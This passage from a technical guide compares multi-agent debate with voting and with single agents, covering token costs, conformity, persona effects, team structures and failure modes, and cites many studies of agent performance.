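Debate's lead of about 13 points over the vote on arithmetic is too large to dismiss as noise, but its four-point lead on GSM8K could easily be chance. Debate also had a larger budget, since three agents generate six answers in two rounds, twice as many as a vote among three. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, debate scored 71.1% and a single answer 63.9%. The team left the vote out of that comparison because individual responses were hard to compare, but this applies only to the biographies in the same experiment, not to option letters.

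In some cases, every agent was wrong at first and the debate still ended on the right answer. For instance, ChatGPT and Google's Bard both miscalculated how long an interrupted download would take, but ChatGPT got it right after reading Bard's attempt. A vote can't do this, because it only chooses among the answers the agents have already given.

### What a debate costs

Suppose n agents debate for r rounds, the question is q tokens long and each answer is L tokens long. The agents generate nrL tokens. In the first round they read only the question, which takes nq tokens in total. If they see only the last round after that, each agent reads the question and n answers, including its own, in each of the remaining r − 1 rounds. The total is

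nrL + nq + (r − 1)n(q + nL)

The table uses three agents, three rounds, a question of 200 tokens and answers of 500 tokens.

| | Generated tokens | Input tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent answers | 4,500 | 1,800 | 6,300 |
| Debate, agents see the last round | 4,500 | 10,800 | 15,300 |
| Debate, agents see the whole transcript | 4,500 | 15,300 | 19,800 |

Even the debate that needs fewer tokens uses enough for almost 22 independent answers. Input grows with the square of the number of agents, because every agent reads every other agent's output. Going from three agents to six more than triples that debate's total, to 48,600 tokens.

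The difference in cost is smaller. At the Claude Sonnet 5 prices used earlier, and without caching, the cheaper debate costs 6.7 cents and the nine answers cost 4.9 cents. A debate also takes longer, because each round can start only after the slowest answer in the previous round is finished.

Reading peers' messages can also leave an agent fewer tokens for its own reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) studies settings in which an agent's reading and writing share one token window. If the window is 2,000 tokens, the question 200 and each message 500, an agent with two peers has 800 tokens left for reasoning, while an independent voter, which reads no messages, has 1,800. With four peers, the messages and the question no longer fit in the window.

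Across five open models and four reasoning tasks, self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 such settings, and debate did significantly better in only 0.5%. Self-consistency's advantage was largest with small context windows and nearly disappeared with large ones. So debate did worse mainly when reading other agents' answers left too little room in the context window to solve the problem, which may not happen with the long context windows of current models.

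### Why an exchange may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that essentially all of the gain from debate comes from voting. In their mathematical model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. For example, an agent with a count of three for the right answer and two for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. After a round of debate, the agent adds one to an answer's count for each time it read that answer.

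Suppose three agents start with those counts and each reads all three answers, including its own.

| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each agent's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The average of the new chances, weighted by their probabilities, is still exactly 60%. Individual debates move towards or away from the right answer, but the expected chance stays the same from round to round, which makes the process a martingale. This result holds when an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does for identical copies at the start.

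In this example, debate does slightly worse than voting. A vote over the three first answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote after the exchange is right 64.2% of the time, because the same good or bad luck now affects all the agents. A vote over nine independent answers would be right 73.3% of the time.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. An agent that recognizes a correct derivation would give right answers more weight, and its accuracy would rise. The theorem therefore applies only if agents can't tell good arguments from bad, which we need experiments to determine.

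Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over both models, a single answer scored 67.0%, a vote over the five first answers scored 74.7%, and two rounds of ordinary debate scored 71.5%. The agents' average accuracy stayed about the same from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

On arithmetic with Qwen, however, a single answer scored 81.4%, the vote scored 99.0%, and three rounds of debate scored only 67.0%. If debate had left each agent's chance of being right unchanged, the score should have fallen only to about 81%, even if the agents agreed completely, so some exchanges probably made the answers worse.

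The team also tried to steer the debate towards right answers. In one version with Qwen, agents adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, this raised the average score from about 71% to 76%, just below the plain vote's 76.9%. When the experimenters used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, the score reached 83%. Debate could therefore beat the vote if agents had a way to tell which answers to keep.

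### A large test on small models

In September 2026, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng ran the largest of these comparisons in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, with 23 open-weight models and more than 5,500 runs. The models had between 0.6 billion and 109 billion parameters, mostly under 35 billion. The main comparison was between a three-round debate among three agents and a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the models, on four tasks of 100 questions each.

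| Method | Arithmetic expressions | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonSenseQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 91.2 | 87.9 | 69.9 | 72.6 | 80.4 |
| Nine votes | 90.6 | 91.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 84.8 |
| Debate | 91.5 | 91.2 | 76.5 | 78.3 | 84.4 |
| Debate with personas | 90.0 | 88.5 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 81.9 |

Debate scored four points higher than a single answer, and so did the vote, which involved no discussion. The vote was significantly better than debate on CommonSenseQA, and their other differences were too small to distinguish from zero. Debate generated about as many tokens as the vote but used 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long.

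On a fifth task, writing biographies of computer scientists, 54.6% of checkable claims were correct for one agent, 55.6% for debate and 64.6% for nine independent drafts. The last figure pools the claims from all nine drafts, so it isn't the accuracy of any biography a user would receive.

After reading other agents' answers, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of the cases the team tracked and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Debate can still tie with voting despite this net gain, because agents can become more accurate just by joining the majority. If three agents are each independently right 60% of the time and all adopt the majority's answer, each is then right 64.8% of the time, but the group's answer doesn't change.

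In ten teams that combined different models, the score rose from 84.6% with no exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% for up to four exchanges. One exchange therefore improved on a vote over the team's first three answers, perhaps partly by resolving three-way ties. A developer who wants that gain can stop after one exchange, or collect more votes.

#### Personas

Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether debate works better when the agents reason differently. They wrote personas with unusual reasoning styles, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and gave each model the three that were furthest apart in its internal representation. Average accuracy was 4.4 points lower on CommonSenseQA and 2.7 points lower on GSM8K than in debate without personas. Ministral-3-8B's drop from 72% to 39% accounts for about a third of the average loss on CommonSenseQA.

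The personas themselves seem to have caused the loss, not the difficulty of building on arguments from very different characters. In a test of persona teams arranged in 11 steps from most similar to most different, the most similar teams lost the most, 7.3 points on CommonSenseQA and over four on both GSM8K and MMLU. The most different teams lost less.

The content of the personas may explain some of that pattern. The near-identical teams were made up of evaluators who each focused on a single measure, which is a poor way to approach a quiz question. The effects of different personas varied by up to 21 points, and persona length explained less than 9% of that variation.

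Ordinary professional roles may do less damage. Du and colleagues' score on MMLU rose from 71.1% to 74.2% when the agents played a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, though the difference is only about three questions. Choi and colleagues' agents with professional roles scored up to 84.2% on medical questions after debate and 82.4% with a vote.

#### Teams of different models

Different models make partly different mistakes, so models in a mixed debate may be able to correct each other. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, and the gap was almost the same on a second set of questions.

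Team accuracy depended mainly on how good the members were, ranging from 93.7% for teams of strong models to 75.6% for teams of weak ones. On knowledge questions, some weaker teams beat their own best member by ten points or more, but in those cases voting improved accuracy more than debate did, by 16.4 points against 13.5. Mixing models helped, and voting was enough to get the benefit.

Some teams, however, did better with debate than with the vote. Teams of only strong models gained 0.4 points, and five-agent teams of four models, with the weakest one included twice, gained 2.8 points on MMLU. Both results were statistically significant, but the study compared many combinations, and a few would come out ahead by chance.

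#### When the transcript no longer fits

In one comparison, debate first scored 1.8 points below the vote, mostly because the scoring program counted empty answers as wrong. Five reasoning models wrote such long answers that the transcript filled the context window the server allowed, and later rounds came back empty. In some debates with seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, over 93% of the final answers were empty. After the team reran the affected debates with a larger window, the gap shrank to less than 0.1 points.

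A different limit, on answer length, favoured debate. On the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, some reasoning models had only 4,096 tokens for each answer. Many independent answers were cut off before they were complete, while debating agents could start from their peers' work and finish. Debate therefore seemed to beat a vote among the independent answers by 3.2 points. When all the agents had enough tokens, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

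Without these corrections, one could have used the same models to report either that debate fails or that it works. A developer who runs a debate should count the empty answers in each round and make sure the context window can hold the number of agents times the number of rounds times the length of the longest answer. For example, three agents that each write 20,000 tokens per round for three rounds need room for 180,000 tokens.

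### Conformity

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with isolated revision. Ten copies of a model answered hard mathematics and science questions, then revised their answers twice. In the debate, each copy read the other nine copies' answers before revising. In the isolated version, each copy received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, and its accuracy was equal or lower.

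Agents adopted the most common answer in up to 85.5% of cases. In the worst setting, reading peers' reasoning led agents to abandon 70.0% of their correct answers. Conformity was already high when each agent read only two peers, so showing agents fewer answers may not prevent it.

The 85.5% doesn't by itself show that debate did harm, because joining the majority is a fault only when the majority is wrong. Neither does the gap of up to 32.3 points between how often at least one agent had the right answer and how often the group chose it, since any vote has such a gap, even among agents that never communicate. The comparison with isolated revision is better evidence, but the scaffold cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, and agents can't check an argument that breaks off in the middle.

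Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, use a simple model to describe how wrong answers mislead agents. An agent that reads k wrong answers is right with probability e^(−αk), where α measures how easily it is misled. With α = 0.2, the agent has an 82% chance of being right after reading one wrong answer and 55% after reading three. To reduce this effect, they have agents judge the previous answers and hide those that seem wrong before the next round. This generally did better than ordinary debate, but it can't filter out wrong answers that the agents don't recognize.

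Du and colleagues noticed in 2023 that their agents tended to agree with each other, perhaps because of how developers train models to respond to people. Prompts that made agents hold on to their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

Telling newer models to be friendly or hostile in a debate may change only their tone. Qian had committees of GPT-5.6 models, some mixed with open-weight models, debate opinion questions. Members said they strongly agreed with a peer in 71 to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10 to 19% when told to be hostile. Whatever their tone, they kept their original answer in 92 to 97% of comparisons between the start and end of a debate. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so this doesn't measure accuracy, but it suggests that a heated transcript is poor evidence that members reconsidered their answers.

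### Whether larger models would gain more

To benefit from debate, a model has to recognize a good argument that it did not produce itself. Larger models may be better at this, so results from small models don't show whether debate helps larger ones. In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, personas reduced accuracy less in more capable models. The largest model, Llama-4-Scout, scored higher with persona debates than with voting on both MMLU (87% against 83%) and CommonSenseQA (91% against 89%). These scores come from one model and 100 questions per test, so they are only weak evidence that debate helps larger models.

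Small models are practical to test because they are cheap enough to run thousands of times and still get many benchmark questions wrong. A leading model solves nearly all of GSM8K, which leaves little for debate to improve. The tasks that leading models fail are often long ones, such as changing a large program, where a scaffold can't count matching answers as it can with letters or numbers. Debate might be more useful on those tasks because a simple vote is impossible, but these experiments didn't test that.

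Larger models could also gain less. A reasoning model already proposes and rejects alternatives before it answers, so a debate may repeat that work. And if strong models change their answers as rarely on factual questions as Qian's did on opinion questions, most debates would leave the answers unchanged.

### The case for debate

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared self-consistency, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents, in which a model reads several drafts and combines them. They tested 34 configurations on MMLU-Pro and a set of hard reasoning tasks. The multi-agent methods kept improving after self-consistency had stopped, especially on more complicated tasks. The gain on MMLU-Pro reached 7.1 points with 20 times the computation of a single chain of thought.

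Nguyen and colleagues suggest that one reason Wunderlich and colleagues got a more favourable result is that they gave each agent its own context, so reading didn't reduce the room for reasoning. That result also covers more than debate. The study's clearest design advice is about mixture-of-agents, which is most efficient when there are more parallel drafts than combining steps. Having one call read many drafts is much less involved than running several rounds of discussion.

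The literature as a whole is less favourable. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine published studies of multi-agent systems. The agents beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also included a repeated-sampling baseline. They did not beat that baseline in 53 of these. They did in the other 70, but beating a vote that used fewer tokens doesn't show that the discussion helped.

#### A better protocol for finding errors

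*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that when debate fails, the instructions are often at fault. Agents told to win an argument exaggerate and invent evidence, and agents told to reach agreement drop objections that matter. In the paper's alternative, two different models answer first, and if they disagree, each adds evidence the other has missed, concedes correct points and names weaknesses in its own case. A judge then decides.

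They tested this on finding errors in GPT-4's responses. The main score, F2, combines the share of real errors that were found with the share of flagged errors that were real, giving more weight to the first. The table shows average scores out of 100 for GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | F2 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B alone | 81.7 |
| Vote between the two | 81.5 |
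| Debate to win | 56.4 |
| Debate to reach agreement | 85.0 |
| Collaborative debate | 86.3 |

The collaborative version also beat a vote that used up to 28 calls, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain. Over ten repetitions, it led the better single model by 2.6 points. Some of that lead may come from raising more alarms, because in the main test the lead was 4.1 points on F2 but only 1.4 on a score that weights both shares equally.

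The debaters also had to quote their evidence, and a program checked each quotation against the source. That check is external feedback, which a plain exchange of opinions lacks. Developers could add it to other methods.

Debate helps only if the partner is good enough. When GPT-4o mini debated the much weaker Mistral Small, collaborative debate scored 79.4 over ten repetitions, below the 81.0 that GPT-4o mini scored alone. Debate to reach agreement scored only 76.9, apparently because the better model gave up correct judgements to reach a consensus.

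#### Agents that hold different information

The theoretical case for debate is strongest when no agent has all the evidence, for instance when one airline agent can read the booking and another the payment record. Qian cites an experiment by Kenton and others on supervision, in which debate helped a judge who couldn't see the article that the debaters were discussing. Results were mixed on tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information.

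Agents still have to share the right facts and combine them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave copies of an open-weight model different parts of the evidence for four-option questions. Debate beat a vote that had a smaller budget, but it scored below both random guessing and a control in which agents received messages with mismatched content. If the evidence fits in one prompt and nothing prevents sharing it, giving it all to a single agent is simpler and should be tried first.

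### When to vote, when to debate and when to do neither

A vote is the better default when answers are easy to compare and the model is right more often than not. If answers are too long or varied for a vote, a developer can have one model call read several drafts and write the final answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends this as the baseline for debates about free-form answers.

Debate is worth testing when different models of similar strength are looking for errors, when agents hold evidence that they can't simply pool, or when a vote has produced no agreement. Hu and colleagues found support for the last case. On the 74 MuSiQue questions where three answers from Llama 3.1 8B all differed, debate raised accuracy from 16% to 35%, correcting 16 answers and spoiling 2. When at least two answers agreed, debate did slightly more harm than good.

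Debating only when all three answers differed raised overall accuracy over the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but these gains are too small to rule out chance. This rule would also miss about two thirds of the cases where debate corrected Llama's vote, because at least two of the three answers agreed on the same mistake.

When a program can check the answer, testing works better than either method because a test can pick out a correct answer that only one agent found. Neither method can supply a fact that no agent has read. If the model already answers nearly every question correctly, both methods mostly add computation.

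If debate seems worth trying, one exchange is a sensible start, with instructions to quote evidence and to change an answer only for a stated reason. The developer should save the first answers, because a vote over them uses no extra tokens and shows what the exchange added. The developer should then compare the debate with a vote over independent answers that uses the same total number of tokens. For three agents, one exchange, and the question and answer lengths used above, that is about 12 answers. The same comparison applies to teams of agents that divide the work instead of repeating it.

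## Dividing a task among several agents

Agents in a debate all work on the whole question, but a team can also divide a task so that each agent does a different part. This can save time, and it lets the team process more material than one model handles well at once. But each agent has access only to its own part and what the others send it, so information can get lost whenever one agent passes work to another.

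### Teams built from roles

The first well-known teams of language-model agents appeared in 2023 and divided work by role. In CAMEL, one agent played a user and another an assistant. The user might be a stock trader who wants a trading program, and the assistant a programmer who writes it. The user agent gave one instruction at a time, and the assistant carried it out. ChatDev imitated a software company, with pairs of agents, such as a technical director and a programmer, discussing each step of design, coding and testing. MetaGPT used similar roles, but its agents handed over documents, such as a list of requirements or a system design, instead of chatting. These documents had a fixed format, which makes an agent less likely to leave something out.

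Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends dividing work by what each agent needs to read. If several agents were moving a large codebase to a new framework, for instance, each would take one service and do everything for it, including the tests. Dividing work by role is not always a good idea, because a designer, a programmer and a tester all need to know much the same things about a program.

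### The main structures

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. A turn in the table is one round of reasoning and response by one agent.

| Structure | Who exchanges messages | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 7.2 |
| Independent workers | Nobody; the scaffold joins their outputs | 11.4 |
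| Coordinator with workers | The coordinator and each worker | 27.7 |
| Peers | Every agent with every other, in rounds as in a debate | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | The coordinator and each worker, plus some of the workers with one another | 44.3 |

Among n peer agents, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might need to communicate, which is 3 pairs for three agents and 45 for ten. A coordinator with n workers needs only n connections, but everything the workers learn from one another has to pass through it.

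Agents can also share a database or file that they all read and write. Findings then can't get lost passing through a coordinator, but two agents may investigate the same lead or keep answering each other's notes. Anthropic therefore advises having the agents stop after, for example, a time limit or several rounds without a new finding.

### One research task with three workers

Suppose an airline wants to know whether to let basic economy customers change their flights for a fee. A coordinator splits the question into three assignments and writes the recommendation at the end.

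| Agent | Reads | Cannot see | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The request and three short reports | The pages and records behind the reports | A recommendation |
| Worker 1 | Competitors' fare rules | Booking records, regulations | What competitors allow and charge |
| Worker 2 | The airline's booking records | Competitors' rules, regulations | The expected income from a fee |
| Worker 3 | Consumer regulations | Competitors' rules, booking records | The legal limits on such a fee |

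Worker 1 finds that competitors allow these changes only on domestic flights. Worker 2 doesn't know this and estimates the income for all routes. If worker 1 reports the restriction, the coordinator can ask worker 2 for an estimate for domestic flights only. If worker 1 leaves it out, nobody can correct the estimate, because the coordinator never reads the fare rules. According to Anthropic, details often disappear in this way after several handoffs.

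The assignments matter just as much, since a worker's prompt usually contains nothing else at the start. Willison published one that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote for a worker. In it, Claude Code asked the worker to find the code that displays differences between chapter versions, listed four kinds of code to look for, and suggested directories and search terms.

Dividing the work can reduce the number of input tokens, because each worker rereads only its own history. With a starting prompt of 4,000 tokens and 1,000 more per step, a single agent that takes 30 steps reads 555,000 tokens. Three workers that take ten steps each read 255,000 in total, and two calls to the coordinator might add 12,000. The team can duplicate some work and still read less than the single agent, as long as no worker takes more than 15 steps. The saving in money is smaller. At the cached prices used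 earlier, the input costs about 19 cents for the single agent and 16 cents for the team.

### Where teams gained and lost

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, a structure and a benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same tools and task prompts for every structure. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for two kinds of team, all in percent.

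| Benchmark | Single agent | Coordinator with workers | Independent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | +80.8 | +57 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | −1.2 | −11 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | +0.2 | −35 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | −50.3 | −70.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2 | −3.1 | −14.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | −19.2 | +1.7 |

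Across all teams and benchmarks, the average relative change was −0.3%. The largest gain was about 28 percentage points, and the largest loss was about 40. Peers did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%).

Judging by the logs, financial analysis and planning probably had such different results because the financial work was easier to divide usefully. For a question about a merger, one worker could read the news, another the company's official filings and a third the effects on operations, while a single agent ran its searches one by one and covered less. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The recipe took one search and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful.

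The results for independent workers provide little evidence about voting, because the scaffold only joined their outputs, without comparing them or choosing the most common answer.

It is also unclear how closely the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues gave every structure the same maximum number of iterations in total and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for all of them. Yet they also report that a single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as a coordinator with workers, although the two had nearly the same success rate. By that count, the team must have used about three times as many tokens. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the gain on financial analysis, while too small a total budget is a less likely explanation for the losses on planning.

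#### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In it, the effect of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, which they convert to about 45%.

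The threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if only that number varied within its interval, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. When the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks, the second number was no longer a confirmed effect, only what they call a directional pattern. They still describe the decline as their most robust finding, but the coefficient that held up under this check is the one for the single agent's success rate on its own, which mainly shows that teams of agents do better on tasks where single agents also do better.

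Chance may also explain some of the decline. Each configuration attempted only 20 tasks on the software and command-line benchmarks. A single agent that scored above 45% by luck would make the team look worse, even if the two were equally good.

How well a task divides seems to affect a team's gains more than how well a single agent already performs. It makes sense that teams gain less when a single agent leaves less to fix, but the benchmark averages only loosely fit a fixed threshold for single-agent success. A team of peers improved on a single agent that already solved 62.9% of office tasks, while a team with a coordinator did worse than a single agent that solved only 34.4% of command-line tasks.

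#### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues used the tokens in the logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They report this as error amplification, which was 17.2 times for independent workers, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for a coordinator with workers. The increase in failed tasks was much smaller. By the reported success rates, independent workers failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, which is 1.18 times as many. The 17.2 figure is hard to interpret because independent workers don't coordinate at all, and error amplification didn't significantly predict success in the regression.

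Their counts of error types are more useful. Agents left out a necessary fact from earlier in the task in 15.8 to 25.2% of cases at baseline and in 8.3% with a coordinator, which could compare the workers' reports. Misread messages and conflicting assignments affected 1.8% of cases with a coordinator, 3.2% with peers and 12.4% with a hybrid. The hybrid's extra connections created more opportunities for misunderstanding.

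#### Predicting the best structure

The regression picked the best of the five structures for 87% of the configurations that the team left out when fitting it, compared with 54% for a formula based on model capability alone and 20% for random choice. However, the left-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the data used to fit it. Predicting success rates on a new benchmark was difficult, so a developer with a new kind of task shouldn't expect to choose correctly 87% of the time.

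The formula also explains only a modest share of the variation in success rates. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, where 1 would mean perfect prediction of results left out of the fit. A much simpler formula, using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360. This is compatible with the 87% figure, because choosing a structure requires only ranking the structures correctly for a task, not predicting their success rates.

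### One agent and teams at equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela's argument that a team's messages can't add information assumes that a single agent uses its full context perfectly, so they also tested the argument. Without tools, one agent and several kinds of team answered questions that require combining several facts. Each method had the same limit on thinking tokens, which don't include prompts or final answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

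| Thinking-token limit | One agent | Workers in sequence | Workers in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.0 |

At the higher limits, the single agent often used fewer tokens than it was allowed. On one set of questions with a limit of 10,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B used about 1,300 as a single agent and 4,850 as a team of four roles, yet the team scored less than a point higher.

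Teams did better at 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for any useful reasoning. The limit also may not have counted the messages workers sent one another, which would have given teams more room to reason.

With Google's Gemini models, Tran and Kiela could match only the thinking budgets they requested, not the computation that took place, because Gemini treats the budget as a guide and a call can exceed it. On one set of questions, with a requested budget of 100 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% as one agent and 65.4% as workers in sequence, but Google's software reported 84 thinking tokens for the single agent and 281 for the team. The reported counts are also doubtful. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with a budget of 10,000, the software reported 1,687 thinking tokens, while the visible thoughts came to roughly 360.

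Another exception occurred at larger budgets. On MuSiQue with 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.4% with debate and 41.4% as a single agent prompted to consider several interpretations first. At 5,000 tokens, the gap shrank to 1.5 points, which could be chance.

One experiment damaged Qwen3-30B's thinking text before the model answered, to test what happens when an agent uses its context badly. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent scored 24.3% and the workers in sequence scored 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the workers led by 22.5% to 20.0%. When up to 30 irrelevant sentences were inserted instead, the single agent stayed ahead. These results fit the theory, but the damage affected the model's own reasoning and not its source material, so they don't show how the comparison would change with long or cluttered documents.

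### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports a much better result for teams of agents. A lead agent saves a plan in case its prompt outgrows the context window, then gives several workers different parts of the question. Each worker runs its own searches and reports back. The lead agent then sends out more workers or passes the findings to another agent, which adds the citations.

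A team of agents led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 workers, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tasks. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched too slowly and failed.

The team also used more tokens. Anthropic says its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat and single agents use about 4 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

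This is consistent with Tran and Kiela's results. Their agents had no tools and nothing long to read, so a team could only rework information that a single agent already had. Anthropic's worker agents bring in new information from hundreds of pages, which might not fit in one context window. We don't know how well a single agent would do with the same number of tokens, for instance by working through the companies in turn and keeping short notes on each.

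Anthropic gave the lead role to the stronger model, but the stronger model may be more useful as a worker. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with the reverse, for all three model families.

### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri and colleagues (2025), identifies 14 ways that teams of agents fail and sorts them into three groups. People who labelled the same logs mostly agreed (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

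Specification failures come from the design of the team or the task, as when an agent ignores its assignment or fails to stop when it should. Misalignment between agents includes withholding a fact another agent needs or guessing instead of asking for clarification. Verification failures occur when the team doesn't check the result properly or finishes too early. In the airline example, an estimate that covers the wrong routes could come from any of the three: a vague assignment, a report that omits the restriction, or a coordinator that doesn't compare the reports.

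Grouping the failures is useful because each group needs a different fix. A better model may not help if the assignment never mentioned domestic flights. Adding a checking agent may not help unless it knows what to look for. Anthropic warns that a checker told only to judge whether the output is good will approve almost anything.

### Larger teams and selective delegation

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents develop web applications, with roles such as product manager, architect and engineer. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they call the optimum. But total token use kept rising with team size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. The average falls at first because each new agent adds fewer tokens than the existing agents use on average, so the fall doesn't show that adding agents improves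 the application.

Much larger teams have succeeded on tasks that suit them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using a shared database. A formal proof is unusually easy to divide because it consists of many smaller statements, an agent can rely on a statement without reading its proof, and a program can check every proof.

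A team of 16 agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, when the agents tried to compile an operating-system kernel without dividing the task, they all ran into the same bug, so 16 agents were no better than one. The solution was to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a few with the new one. If the kernel then failed to start, the bug was in how the new compiler handled those few files. Each agent got a different set of files and therefore a different bug to fix. The method works less well for bugs that appear only when certain files are combined.

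Some developers now delegate less for everyday work. Anthropic advised in October 2026 that an agent can give better results, at lower cost and with less delay, if it has fewer workers and receives instructions and tools only as it needs them. GitHub made its command-line coding agent more selective about delegating and tested the change on real users. Waiting time in the slowest sessions fell by about 5%, with no loss of quality.

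### A test for dividing work

A task is a good candidate for a team if it meets four conditions.

The parts should be independent, so that each worker can finish without knowing what the others have found. A developer can check this by listing what each part needs as input. If each part needs the result of the one before it, the workers will mostly wait for one another. The steps in changing a flight booking depend on each other in this way, because the agent can't choose a new flight before it knows the fare rules.

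The interfaces should be small, meaning that a worker can pass on everything that matters in a short report. If each of three reports has a 5% chance of leaving out something essential, all three will be complete only 86% of the time. If a single agent would succeed in 60% of cases, the team must succeed in 70% of the cases with complete reports to match it. A fixed report format helps, with places for the sources, the exceptions and anything the worker couldn't establish.

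Each part of the work should be checkable before the coordinator uses it, ideally by a test or a trusted program. For research, another agent can compare each claim with its source, which is easier than judging a whole report.

Finally, the task should involve more material than one context handles well. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) describes long coding sessions that fill up with files and abandoned ideas, which makes responses slower and more expensive. A worker can read the material instead and return only what the main agent needs. If the material fits comfortably in one prompt, a single agent avoids the risk of losing something in a summary.

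The airline's research question meets most of these conditions, provided that the coordinator first decides which routes the workers should cover. One coordinator and two or three workers would be a sensible start, because Kim and colleagues estimate that going from three agents to six nearly triples the number of turns. The developer should compare the team with a single agent that has the same total budget and can keep notes. Even if the team is no more accurate, it may be worth using if it finishes in a third of the time.

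## Standing instructions and changes of model

Much of what an agent reads is the same for every task. Developers build up this material over months, often by adding a rule after a failure, and tend to keep it when they switch to a newer model. Some of it is then meant to correct habits that the new model doesn't have.

### What an agent carries from task to task

| Material | Typical content | When the model reads it |
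|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The product, the tools and general rules | On every call |
| Repository file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Build commands, coding conventions, an overview of the code | From the start of every session in that repository |
| Skill | A procedure for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and templates | A short description at the start, the rest when the agent opens it |
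| Stored lessons | Notes from earlier runs | When the scaffold loads them or the agent looks them up |

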